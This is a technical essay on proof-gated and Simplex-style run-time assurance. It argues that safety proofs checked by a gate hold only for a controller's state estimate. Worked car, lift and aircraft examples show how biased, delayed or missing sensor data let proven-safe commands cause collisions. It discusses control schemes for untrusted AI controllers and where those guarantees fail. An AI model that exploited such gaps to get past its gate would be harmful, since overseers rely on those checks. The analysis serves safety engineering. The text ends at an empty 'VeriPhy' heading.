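# Safety proofs about a controller's state estimate and safety in the physical world

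## What does a proof that a command is safe say, and about what?

A safety proof for a controlled machine is a mathematical argument that the machine never enters a state defined as harmful, such as a car touching an obstacle, as long as it follows stated rules. The argument is about a model, which consists of equations for how the machine moves and a description of what its controller may do. Engineers have written such proofs for driving functions, landing gear and many other systems, usually once, before the machine goes into service. More recently, *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed requiring a proof at the moment of action. Secure hardware would check each physical action against a formal specification before it happens, so a drone would not fly and a DNA synthesiser would not run without a proof of safety.

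The scheme is appealing because the commands can come from a system that no one understands or trusts. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one takes little computation, and nobody, however clever, can prove a false theorem. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) develops the scheme for AI agents that make payments and bookings. A program called the Airlock runs an agent's request only after checking a proof that the request respects an agreed contract.

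Both proposals build on proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which a program arrives with a proof that it is safe to run. That proof is typically about the computer itself. It might show, for instance, that the program uses data only in the ways its type allows, and the values in the proof are the values in the machine. As Jackson points out in *The meaning of requirements* (1997), a programmer can treat the computer as a formal system because its builders took care that it behaves as the manual describes. A car's distance from a wall, however, is a fact about the world outside the computer, which holds only an estimate of it that can be wrong.

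### The machine and its parts

In control engineering, the plant is the physical thing being controlled, such as a car, a reactor or a heated room. Its true state consists of the physical quantities that determine whether harm occurs. For a car heading towards a wall, these are its actual distance from the wall and its actual speed. No computer has direct access to them. Sensors, such as a radar or a wheel-speed counter, convert physical quantities into numbers. Software called the estimator combines those numbers, often with a model of how the plant moves, into a state estimate. The rest of the software uses the values for distance and speed in this estimate.

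A controller then proposes a command. A gate between the controller and the actuators (the motors, brakes or valves) checks the command's certificate, which is a proof or other evidence that the command is safe. The gate passes the command only if the check succeeds. Otherwise, a fallback controller takes over. The fallback is a simple program that engineers have verified, and in a car it may do nothing but brake. The trusted computing base consists of every component whose failure can break the safety guarantee, even if all the others work correctly. It includes the sensors and the estimator but, by design, excludes the controller that proposes commands.

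In *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022) verify a driving function in which a nominal controller, which may be any algorithm, requests an acceleration, and a safety controller evaluates the request and sends on a safe value. Their top-level goal is that the car keeps a safe distance to objects in front of it on the road. The requirement they derive from this goal is about a software module's output, namely that the decision module always outputs a safe acceleration request. They verify this module but not Sense, the separate module that supplies the vehicle's state.

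### A car and a wall

For example, a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Braking always decelerates it at 5 m/s² or more, and its engine can accelerate it at no more than 2 m/s². The computer makes a decision every 0.1 s, and each decision holds until the next. If the controller issues a command to accelerate, when is it safe for the gate to allow it?

A car at speed v that brakes at rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 20 m/s with b = 5 m/s², that is 400/10 = 40 m. The invariant in this example is d ≥ v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the wall. An invariant is a condition on the state that implies safety and, once true, stays true under every permitted command.

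Permission to accelerate takes more than the invariant, because the car will spend a tenth of a second going faster and getting closer before the computer decides again. In that time it covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m, and its speed rises to 20.2 m/s. From there the brakes need 20.2²/10 = 40.80 m. With T for the length of a cycle and a for the acceleration, the condition is

d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b) = 2.01 + 40.80 = 42.81 m,

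or about 42.8 m.

The safety proof is an induction over cycles. Suppose the invariant holds at the start of a cycle. If the gate passes the command, the condition just derived ensures that the invariant also holds at the end. If the gate rejects the command, the fallback controller brakes, and every metre the car covers while braking shortens its remaining stopping distance by at least a metre, so the invariant still holds. Therefore, if the car is able to stop at the start of the first cycle, it remains able to stop whatever commands the controller issues.

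*Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012), a survey of logics for systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion, gives the example of a car that accelerates slightly too long behind another one. By the time it brakes, no choice within its physical limits can prevent the crash. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to a set of rules for automated driving, contains the corresponding calculation for a car that follows another. It adds the distance the following car covers while accelerating through its response time to its braking distance from the higher speed, then compares the total with the distance the car in front travels in the meantime.

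### One predicate, two statements

Safe(s, u) means that a car in state s can carry out command u for one cycle and still stop in time. At 20 m/s, "accelerate" is safe exactly when d ≥ 42.8 m. The gate has access only to the state estimate, not to d itself, so the same predicate gives two different statements, one about the car's actual state and one about the estimate.

| What the gate checks | What people want |
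|---|---|
| Safe(estimate, command) | Safe(true state, command) |
| The computed distance is at least 42.8 m | The actual distance is at least 42.8 m |

The left-hand statement does not imply the right-hand one, because two numbers can differ even if a programmer gave them the same name. The inference needs a further premise relating them. The simplest candidate, that the estimate equals the true state, is false for every real sensor.

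The useful version has two parts. One is the accuracy premise: the true state lies within a stated error bound of the estimate. The other is a stricter check: the command is safe for every state within that bound. With x for the true state, x̂ for the estimate and e for the bound,

if |x − x̂| ≤ e, and Safe(s, u) holds for every s with |s − x̂| ≤ e, then Safe(x, u).

The conclusion follows directly, because the true state is among the states that the check covered. The gate can do the stricter check by itself, using only the estimate, the bound and some arithmetic. The arithmetic does not test the accuracy premise, which is a claim about the world.

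The premise is sufficient for safety but not necessary, since a badly wrong estimate does no harm if the road happens to be clear for 200 m. The direction of the error also matters. Underestimating the distance to the wall or overestimating the speed only makes the car drive more cautiously, so this example needs only a one-sided premise, that the wall is no closer than estimated and the car is no faster. This is a weaker claim than a two-sided bound and easier to defend. A car that has to stay between the two edges of a lane still needs a two-sided bound on its position, because an error in either direction could take it over an edge.

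Ciliberto and colleagues put the same structure in general terms. They write ρ(w, s) when the recorded state s is a valid description of the world w. They prove in one theorem that the recorded state satisfies the contract at every instant. This does not prove that the world is safe; a payment recorded within budget, they note, does not establish that the service charged no further fees. To prove that the world is also safe, they add two assumptions. Fidelity means that the record stays a valid description as execution proceeds. Adequacy means that any world which a compliant record validly describes is safe.

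For the car, a valid description is an estimate within the error bound. Fidelity means that the accuracy premise holds continuously, not just once, and adequacy corresponds to the check over all states within the bound. Arithmetic can often establish adequacy, as it does here, but fidelity depends on how the sensors and everything around them behave.

### A valid proof and a collision

Suppose the wall is 40 m away, but the sensor reads 45 m. The speed reading is correct. The controller sends an acceleration command with a certificate that reduces to the inequality 45 ≥ 42.81. The proof is valid, so the gate passes the command.

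A tenth of a second later, the car is 37.99 m from the wall and moving at 20.2 m/s. If the sensor still reads 5 m too far, it shows 42.99 m. Accelerating for another cycle and then stopping would take 43.65 m, so the gate rejects the next request and the fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s². The car needs 40.80 m to stop but has only 37.99 m, so it hits the wall at √(20.2² − 2 × 5 × 37.99) ≈ 5.3 m/s, about 19 km/h.

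At the moment of the decision, the car could still have stopped, since it needed 40 m and had 40 m. The accepted command took it out of the states from which the controller can still avoid harm, which Selvaraj and colleagues call the admissible states. Yet no step of the proof is wrong, and every verified component behaved as verified. The invariant, computed from the estimates, also held until impact. At that point the car was moving at 5.3 m/s and needed only 2.8 m to stop, while the sensor still read 5 m, so a log of the estimates would contain no violation.

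A better proof of the same statement would not have prevented the collision. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that even a very powerful AI cannot prove a falsehood, but the collision happened without anyone proving one, since 45 is larger than 42.81. One of their examples of provably compliant hardware is a plane that refuses to fly into buildings. Whether it refuses can depend only on where its computer estimates the plane and the buildings to be.

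A more promising reply is to include the sensor in the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which sets out a family of approaches to AI with quantitative safety guarantees, asks for a world model that covers every future effect relevant to the safety specification and errs on the side of caution where feasible. The guarantee then holds relative to that world model. This is progress because people can read and dispute a premise about the sensor's accuracy once it is written into the model, but the proof still assumes that premise rather than establishing it. If the model had allowed for a sensor error of up to 1 m, the gate would have required 43.8 m, and the reading of 45 m would still have passed.

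### Four kinds of quantity

Software engineers encountered this gap long before anyone proposed proof-gated AI. In *Functional documents for computer systems*, Parnas and Madey (1995) describe what a computer system's documents should contain and distinguish four kinds of quantity. Monitored quantities are things in the world that the system should measure, and controlled quantities are things in the world whose values it should control. Inputs and outputs are the values in the computer's input and output registers. In the failed run, the actual distance of 40 m is a monitored quantity and the 45 m in the register is an input.

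Five relations connect them. NAT describes what nature allows, such as how the car can move. REQ describes which values of the controlled quantities are permissible, given the monitored ones. IN relates monitored quantities to the inputs they may produce, OUT relates outputs to the controlled quantities they may produce, and SOF describes the behaviour of the software. All five relate histories over time and not single values, so a slow sensor is as much a matter for IN as an inaccurate one. The software is acceptable if, for all monitored quantities m, inputs i, outputs o and controlled quantities c,

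IN(m, i) and SOF(i, o) and OUT(o, c) and NAT(m, c) together imply REQ(m, c).

IN is a relation rather than a function because measuring devices are imprecise, so one actual distance may produce many readings. Whether the crash is a software fault or a hardware fault depends on whether IN allows a reading of 45 m for a wall at 40 m. If it does, the implication fails and the gate software is unacceptable. Its designers knew the sensor could be this far off and should have required a longer reading. If IN excludes the pair, the left side of the implication is false, so the implication is true and the software counts as acceptable. Parnas and Madey themselves conclude that when a device relation does not hold, the device is broken and nobody can require the software to meet the system requirements.

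They also offer a partial remedy, which is to write further versions of the relations, each with a weaker IN for a damaged device and a matching weaker REQ, and require the software to satisfy all of them. For the car, such a version might allow errors of up to 10 m and require only that any impact be below a certain speed.

The estimator is software, so in the four-variable model it belongs to SOF, and anyone who wants to show that the software is acceptable has to account for it. A proof-checking gate that starts from the state estimate moves the boundary between IN and SOF further in, so that the sensor and estimator together act as IN. The proof then doesn't cover a bug in the estimator, just as it doesn't cover dirt on the radar.

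Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) extend the four variables to eight in *DesCert*, a project on evidence for certifying safety-critical software. The additions include the operator's commands and the surrounding environment. Their top-level claim has six premises. One of them, SensorAccuracy(Monitored, Input), is the accuracy premise under another name, since it limits the difference between a physical value and its sampled counterpart. The first phase of the project concentrated on another, ControllerOutput, which covers the software. This was reasonable for a software project, but it left the other five premises to be supported elsewhere. *Modelling an Aircraft Landing System in Event-B (Full Report)* (2014), which presents a formal model of landing gear with three copies of each sensor, states the accuracy premise directly: "we assume that sensors are trusted".

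### Requirements, specifications and domain assumptions

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) defines a requirement as a relationship that the customer wants to hold in the environment. It defines a specification as a description of how the machine behaves at its interface with the environment. A specification may mention only phenomena that the machine and the environment share.

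Their example is a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo wants entries never to exceed payments. The computer receives signals for coins and for pushes on the barrier, but none for a person walking in. To turn this requirement into something a programmer can implement, the engineers have to rely on assumptions about the turnstile, including that pushes and entries alternate. If two children squeeze through on one push, that assumption is false, and the zoo loses money even though the software is correct.

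Jackson writes the relationship as E, S ⊢ R, meaning that the requirement R can be deduced from the environment assertions E and the specification S. R describes what we want to be true, while E describes what is true of the environment however the machine behaves. Statements like E are now often called domain assumptions, a term that *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course glossary, takes from a 1997 paper by the same pair.

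A lift shows how much a safety proof can depend on E. In Jackson's example, a floor sensor is on while the lift is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inch above it, and a rising lift travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. A machine that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on therefore stops the rising lift a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the sensor is mounted a foot too high, the program is as correct as before, but the lift stops nearly a foot above the floor.

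For the car, R is that no collision occurs. S is the gate's rule, which is to pass "accelerate" only if the computed distance meets the condition and otherwise to brake. E includes the strength of the brakes, the fact that walls stand still, and the assertion that the actual distance is never shorter than the computed one. In the failed run that last assertion is false, so the deduction of R does not apply.

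| In the failed run | Parnas and Madey | Jackson and Zave |
|---|---|---|
| Actual distance, 40 m | Monitored quantity | Environment phenomenon, not shared with the machine |
| Distance in the register, 45 m | Input | Shared phenomenon under the environment's control |
| Command "accelerate" | Output | Shared phenomenon under the machine's control |
| Actual acceleration, 2 m/s² | Controlled quantity | Environment phenomenon, not shared with the machine |
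| How readings relate to actual distances | IN | Domain assumption, part of E |
| The gate's rule | SOF | Specification S |
| What people want | REQ | Requirement R |

For a proof-checking gate, Safe(true state, command) is a requirement. It cannot be a specification in this sense, because the actual distance is not a phenomenon that the machine shares, and no programmer can write a test for it. Engineers derive Safe(estimate, command) from this requirement by using a domain assumption to eliminate the actual distance. If nobody writes that assumption down, the two statements are easy to confuse.

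Parnas and Madey give sensor error its own relation, which an engineer can hope to fill in from a data sheet. Jackson's E, by contrast, has to hold every relevant fact, and he warns that a general statement about the physical world may have unlimited exceptions and special cases. Looking back on their joint work, Zave writes that for requirements the environment is not merely the most important thing, "it is the only thing". Jackson and Zave's view is less comfortable for a car in traffic, but probably more realistic.

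### How an estimate goes wrong

The accuracy premise can fail in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Bounded noise is the mildest of these. For example, readings of a wall at 45 m might always fall between 44.7 m and 45.3 m. An error bound of 0.3 m then covers every reading, and an estimator can narrow the scatter by averaging. But many common models of noise, including the bell curve, put no limit on the size of the error, so under these models a bound holds only with some probability.

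A bias is an error that persists in one direction, like the 5 m error in the crash. If a thousand readings are each 5 m too long, their average is also 5 m too long, and its steadiness is easily mistaken for accuracy. Extra sensors help only if they don't share the cause of the bias. Three radars behind the same misaligned bumper will give matching but wrong readings. A bound can cover a bias only if somebody knows how large the bias can get.

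Delay alone can reproduce the collision, even when the sensor is accurate. If a car travelling at 20 m/s relies on a correct reading of 45 m that is a quarter of a second old, it is now 40 m from the wall. Jackson and Zave ignore the signal delay in their turnstile, which is reasonable for a turnstile at a zoo, and add that where the delay matters, the electrical channel counts as another part of the environment. Shankar and colleagues give a formula for software components that exchange messages, in which the age of a message is at most the transmission delay plus the longest interval between two runs of the sender. If the sender runs at least every 0.1 s and the channel has a delay of 0.05 s, the data can be up to 0.15 s old, and the car covers 3 m in that time.

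Delay is easier to handle than bias because a proof can account for it. If the gate has the age of the data and a limit on how fast the state changes, it can accept a command only when the command is proved safe in every state the plant may have reached since. The Airlock of Ciliberto and colleagues does this by requiring a proof to cover every state that could have been reached in a stated number of control steps after the agent last saw the record. They also point out that a record's validity depends on its meaning. "The service reported this price at noon" stays true even if the price changes. Likewise, "the sensor reported 45 m at noon" stays true but is useless for braking. Braking needs a claim like "the wall is 45 m away", which is wrong by 20 metres after one second if the vehicle is approaching at 20 metres per second.

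An error bound limits the difference between the estimated and true values of a quantity, so it is little help with gross errors. If a perception system misses a lorry or mistakes a wall for open road, the state estimate contains no distance to that obstacle to compare with the true one. When a gate checks the command against every obstacle on its list and the list is empty, the proof succeeds at any speed, because any claim about every member of an empty list is true. If the wall first enters the estimate when it is 20 m away, full braking from 20 m/s still leaves an impact at 14.1 m/s. An engineer could widen the bound to allow for an undetected wall anywhere ahead, but then the gate would never let the car move.

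## Where do Simplex and run-time assurance designs assume the correct state?

The gate and the braking fallback in the car example are a small version of the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 conference paper by Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan on safely upgrading control software while a machine runs. In 2001 Sha described the principle as using simplicity to control complexity. A simple component that engineers can verify protects the machine from a complex component that they can't verify.

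In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting example. An unverified program sorts a list quickly. A small verified component lets the program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any, and then checks that the output is in order. If the check fails or the program is late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, even if a person does the fast program's job.

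Sha notes that in control it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. Simplex therefore checks whether the simple controller can still handle the state that results from the command. Another difference, which Sha doesn't discuss, is that the sorting checker examines the list itself, while a checker on an aircraft has only an estimate of the altitude.

### How the switch works

A Simplex design has an advanced controller, a fallback controller and a decision module, which acts as the gate. It also has a recovery region, a set of states that satisfy every safety limit and that the system never leaves once the fallback is in charge. In each control cycle, the decision module uses the current state and the advanced controller's command to predict the state at the end of the cycle. If the predicted state is in the recovery region, the command goes through. Otherwise the fallback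 takes over and calculates its own command from the current state.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2020 paper, describes a common shortcut. The designer shrinks the recovery region by the maximum distance the state can move in one cycle, and the module switches as soon as the current state is outside the smaller region. The module no longer has to make a prediction, but it still needs the current state.

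Engineers often compute a recovery region using a Lyapunov function. This is a function V of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing while the fallback is in control, like the energy of a swing with friction. Under the fallback, the machine can't leave the set of states where V is at most some constant, because leaving would require V to rise.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a survey of the field, give a small example. The state consists of a position x₁ and a velocity x₂, both of which must stay between −1 and 1, and the command is an acceleration. The fallback commands −x₁ − x₂, so it acts like a spring and a damper. The Lyapunov function is

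V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂².

Under the fallback, V changes at the rate −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the target. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse in which the position never exceeds 0.92 and the velocity 0.96. The ellipse therefore lies within the limits and can serve as the recovery region if the actuator is strong enough to deliver what the fallback commands.

This design uses the true state x in three places where a real machine has to use the estimate x̂ instead. F is the model that predicts the next state, and u is the command.

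| Step | In the proof | In the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction to the next decision | x′ = F(x, u) | x̂′ = F(x̂, u) |
| Switching test | V(x′) ≤ 1 | V(x̂′) ≤ 1 |
| The fallback's own feedback | u = −x₁ − x₂ | u = −x̂₁ − x̂₂ |

Suppose the true position is 0.9 and the velocity is 0.5, but the position estimate is 0.2 too low. The true V is 1.34, so the state is outside the recovery region. The decision module computes V from the estimate and gets 0.93, which would put the state inside the region, so it may leave the advanced controller in control.

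Even an immediate switch to the fallback would not keep the machine within the limit. The fallback would calculate its braking from an incorrect position of 0.7 and brake too gently, so the machine would reach 1.016. With the correct position, the fallback would stop the machine at 0.998, barely within the limit.

With a larger bias, such as a position estimate that is always 1.1 too low, the fallback brings the estimated position to 0 but holds the actual position at 1.1, outside the limit. V still falls to zero, as proved, because it is computed from the estimates.

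The car's fallback is less vulnerable because it uses no feedback. It brakes fully whatever the estimate is, so a wrong estimate can delay the braking but not weaken it. This is a good reason to prefer a crude fallback where a fixed action is safe. But a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in midair, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in a safe area, which requires knowing where the aircraft is.

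### Two controllers, one estimate

The 2019 paper *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* attributes the concept of analytic redundancy to Seto and colleagues, meaning the use of components with different designs but similar interfaces. The different designs make the redundancy useful because a programming error in one controller is unlikely to be in the other. But if the shared interface is a single state estimate, an error in that estimate reaches both controllers and the decision module at the same time.

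Suppose, for illustration, that the advanced controller issues a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours, and the monitor and fallback fail to handle one such command in 10,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous command causes a crash once every 10 million hours. Now suppose the estimator makes an error large enough to cause a crash once every 100,000 hours. The machine then crashes about once every 100,000 hours, and making the fallback ten times more reliable barely changes that rate.

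*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), a paper on recovering from software faults, states that the original Simplex design protects the plant only from faults in the complex controller. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) adds that drawing the channels separately on a diagram does not establish that they are independent. The safety case has to analyse what they share, including sensors, power, processors and timing.

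The Boeing 777, Sha's example of Simplex in service, has two separate kinds of protection. Its normal flight controller should keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of a second controller, which uses control laws from the older 747. The aircraft also has triple-triple redundant hardware. The second controller's control laws cannot replace a second source of information about the aircraft.

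### Checking the fallback's plan at run time

If the plant's equations and limits are linear, engineers can derive a fallback controller and a switching rule by solving a standard optimisation problem. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out that there is no direct method of deriving them for nonlinear plants, and propose a design that needs no verified fallback.

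In Black-Box Simplex, the fallback supplies a plan, which is a list of commands that starts with the advanced controller's command and ends with one the machine can repeat forever, such as staying still. The decision module simulates the plan, or computes all the states it could lead to under disturbances, and accepts it only if every state is within the limits. It stores the last accepted plan. If the next plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the machine carries out the stored plan.

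Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers output, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the decision module is correct. In one of their simulations, neural networks guide 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle. The aircraft stay 1,500 feet apart, although the networks on their own would cause a collision.

Removing the fallback from the trusted computing base is a real gain, but it does not help when the state is wrong. In the formal definition, both controllers and the decision module are functions of the same state. The module may accept a plan only if the plan is safe from that state under every possible disturbance. The definition does not require the plan to be safe from any other starting state.

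In the earlier collision, for example, the plan "accelerate for 0.1 s, then brake to a stop" passes the check because the sensor reads 45 m. The car brakes one cycle later, following the stored plan, and still hits the wall.

The decision module could instead check each plan from every state within the estimate's error bound, because methods for computing reachable states can start from a set of states. The safety theorem would then also need to assume that the true state lies within that bound.

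### State knowledge in the survey

Hobbs and colleagues define a run-time assurance mechanism as a mapping from a state and a desired input to an actual input. They write that an assured mechanism "guarantees safety for the entire system, and for all time", whatever the primary controller does. All five algorithms in their survey take the current state as an input.

The survey's section on uncertainty adds a bounded disturbance to the equations of motion, which can represent gusts of wind or errors in the model. The algorithm there still starts from the exact current state, so it does not account for errors in the estimate of that state.

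Hobbs and colleagues treat sensor failure as a systems engineering problem. They describe a failure monitor that checks for failed or stale sensor signals and prevents the run-time assurance mechanism from acting on incorrect state information. Other checks look for missing "heartbeat" signals from components and for values outside a reasonable range. These checks are simple and catch many faults, but they would miss a reading of 45 m for a wall at 40 m, because it arrives on time and falls within a reasonable range.

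*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) has a theorem about fallback controllers that treats the true state as unknown. The theorem explicitly requires an "error-bounded estimator", for which a known function of time limits the distance between the estimate and the true state.

### Assured data

Aviation engineers might reasonably reply that the proof can take the state as given because another part of the system is responsible for supplying it. ASTM F3269-21, an industry standard from November 2021, makes this division of responsibility explicit. It covers aircraft functions that are too complex to certify in the usual way and explains how to bound their behaviour with run-time assurance.

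Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision of the standard, describe a draft that divides data into assured and unassured. Unassured data may not go directly to the safety monitor or the other run-time assurance components, so a designer cannot connect an unassured camera system straight to the monitor. An Input Manager must first condition the data, check them for consistency, or both. The Input Manager is itself an assured function, and the components that bound a complex function must have the assurance level that function requires.

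The rules are less specific about what makes data good enough. The draft defines assured data as information that the run-time assurance components and the larger system may use directly. This definition does not specify a degree of accuracy, and the description contains no numerical limit on the difference between an assured value and the physical quantity. Designers decide how to implement the Input Manager and may spread its work over the other components.

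*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) presents preliminary NASA recommendations meant to inform regulators and standards bodies. One is that the monitor "shall confirm that the inputs it receives are valid and trusted". Brat and Pai compare this with F3269-IM-004, a requirement in the published standard that the Input Manager output assured data for the safety monitor.

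Another of their recommendations is that conditions that cause the monitored function to fail must not also impair the monitor, and that the two should be independent "to the extent possible". On a strict reading, a design does not comply if one estimator supplies both the advanced controller and the monitor. But "to the extent possible" leaves room for argument, since a second set of sensors adds expense and weight.

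Brat and Pai deliberately prescribe no particular techniques and leave applicants and regulators to decide which are sufficient. This is sensible for a document that has to cover many kinds of aircraft, but much then depends on what "valid" means. A monitor can confirm validity if the word means recent, within range and sent to the right component, and the 45 m reading passes those checks. If "valid" means within 1 m of the truth, the monitor can't confirm it from the reading alone, so someone has to supply an error bound and evidence for it.

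### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter is perhaps the best example of run-time assurance in service. The system predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled to wings level and pulled up at 5 g. If that path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system takes control and flies the manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 on which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

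To predict the recovery, the system needs the aircraft's position, velocity and attitude from its navigation equipment, and the height of the ground from stored digital terrain data. An error in either source can make the ground seem further away than it is, and even perfect navigation would not expose an error in the terrain data. Hobbs and colleagues list a requirement that the terrain data have a resolution and accuracy that "supports safe and nuisance free operation". This is a premise about accuracy, but their generalised list gives no number for it.

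Other requirements deal with failures. Monitors on the supporting subsystems must detect and report any failure, and Auto GCAS must not start a recovery while a failure exists. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a failed inertial navigation system should not allow the aircraft to roll upside down and pull into the ground. The recovery maneuver is the fallback here, and it can cause a crash if it relies on wrong feedback about which way is up.

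Auto GCAS can respond to a detected failure by doing nothing because a pilot is aboard, usually conscious and able to see outside. Its requirements rank "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. An unpiloted machine whose commands must pass a proof-checking gate does not have the option of doing nothing. If its state estimate becomes invalid, the gate has no basis for approving any command, and the fallback may depend on the same estimate.

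Undetected errors have to fit within the safety margin, and the margin has to be small enough for pilots to accept. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 310 m in that time, so if the estimated position lags 310 m behind the aircraft along its path, a recovery planned for 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment begins at that moment. A larger margin would tolerate larger errors, but one pilot in a study of the system said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

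### Variants that tolerate physical faults

Physical damage can invalidate a recovery region even when every sensor is accurate, because the plant no longer moves as the model predicts. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) summarises two Simplex variants that address this. L1-Simplex applies when uncertainty in the plant's dynamics is bounded. Its fallback is an adaptive controller that estimates linear errors in the model and compensates for them. RSimplex uses a robust fault-tolerant controller for a similar purpose and can also handle nonlinear errors.

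Both variants make Simplex more useful for machines that wear out or get damaged, but they assume the fault is a change in how the plant behaves, and a sensor bias may not look like one. In the ellipse example, a constant position error leaves the estimated position and velocity in perfect agreement with the model, so an adaptive controller has no discrepancy to correct. A sensor error that grows over time does create a discrepancy, but the controller may treat it as a change in the plant and compensate for damage that doesn't exist.

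### Simplex in 2026

Recent designs still assume the correct state. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) present a Simplex design that chooses between several fallback controllers and adapts the recovery region to the curvature of the path ahead. The switching rules, the prediction and the fallback controllers all take the state as input.

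They tested the design on a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path, while injecting faults into the main controller. The decision module worked in cycles of 0.05 s. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one cycle ahead kept every deviation to 0.98 m or less. In a more realistic simulator, with wheel slip, sensor noise and satellite position updates once a second, the robot strayed by as much as 3.28 m. The physical robot strayed by as much as 11.44 m. Predicting 15 cycles ahead kept every deviation on the physical test circles below 0.69 m.

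Jäger and colleagues attribute the violations to unmodelled dynamics, and they propose adding wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits to the model. This is plausible, but the tests don't separate errors in the model from errors in the state. The realistic simulator introduced both, and they plot the robot's localisation separately from its true position. Predicting further ahead makes the switch happen earlier, which helps with either kind of error. They mention no independent measurement of the robot's position in the physical runs, so a constant localisation bias might not appear in the reported deviations.

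Other researchers now treat knowledge of the state as a separate problem. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), like its predecessor Perception Simplex, applies the architecture to perception instead of control. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) base a research agenda for machines that use large AI models on Simplex. Their monitor works on the "observable system state", and they acknowledge that some verified properties depend on physical states that no monitor can observe directly. They also warn against treating a machine's model of its surroundings as unquestionable, and want perception components to report "unknown" when their assumptions fail. The decision module could then switch to the fallback controller, but the fallback would still need a reliable state estimate.

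## What has to be trusted once a proof controls the actuator?

The term "trusted computing base" comes from computer security. The Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's 1980s criteria for evaluating secure computers, defined it as all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy, such as a rule that only users with the right clearance may open a secret file. Programs outside the base can be buggy or even malicious without breaking the policy, so designers try to keep the base as small as possible.

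Under the definition, enforcement also depends on administrators entering the correct parameters, such as each user's clearance. If a clerk records a spy as cleared, even a flawless computer will give the spy the file. An office computer needs such an entry only when someone joins or changes jobs, but the gate in the car example needs a new distance and speed from its sensors ten times a second, and no administrator checks them.

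### From the wall to the gate

Suppose the car measures its distance from the wall with a laser. The sensor emits a pulse, times the echo and multiplies half of that time by the speed of light. The echo takes 267 nanoseconds to return from a wall 40 m away and 300 nanoseconds from a wall 45 m away. A timing error of 33 nanoseconds is therefore enough to cause the collision in the earlier example.

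Things other than timing can also go wrong before a number reaches the gate. The examples below are for a car travelling at 20 m/s.

| Link in the chain | Possible fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Transducer, which turns light into an electrical signal | The pulse passes through a glass wall and returns from a brick wall 5 m behind it | The sensor reads 45 m instead of 40 m |
| Mounting | The sensor sits 2 m behind the front bumper and nobody subtracts the 2 m | The bumper is 2 m closer to the wall than computed |
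| Calibration | New tyres have a circumference 3% larger than the software's value | A computed 20 m/s is really 20.6 m/s, which adds 2.4 m to the stopping distance |
| Clock | The sensor's clock is 0.1 s ahead of the gate's | The reading is 0.1 s older than it seems, and the car is 2 m closer |
| Bus, which carries messages between components | One bit flips in a distance sent in centimetres | 4,000 becomes 8,096 |
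| Driver, the software that operates the sensor | After a missed echo, it returns the previous reading | The car gets 2 m closer per cycle while the number stays the same |
| Estimator code | It adds the distance travelled since a reading 0.1 s ago instead of subtracting it | The computed distance is 4 m too long |
| Noise model | It treats 100 errors as independent when they have one cause | The average seems accurate to 0.03 m but is accurate only to 0.3 m |
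| Map | Builders have extended the wall by 5 m since the survey | A distance computed from the map is 5 m too long |
| Initial state | A car that tracks its position by counting wheel turns starts 1 m from where the software places it | The error remains, however accurate the count |

None of these faults invalidates the certificate, and whether some of them occur depends on people who may never have heard of the proof, such as the mechanic who fits the tyres.

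In *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, Goodloe describes similar problems from building monitors at NASA. Even determining whether a monitor can observe the quantities in its specification is often a significant obstacle. Engineers have to ask whether raw readings need filtering, whether they use the specification's coordinate system, and whether anyone can ensure their integrity and provenance.

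The path from the gate to the road must also be trusted. The proof relies on the brakes decelerating the car at 5 m/s². If wet leaves reduce this to 4 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 50 m instead of 40 m.

### VeriPhy

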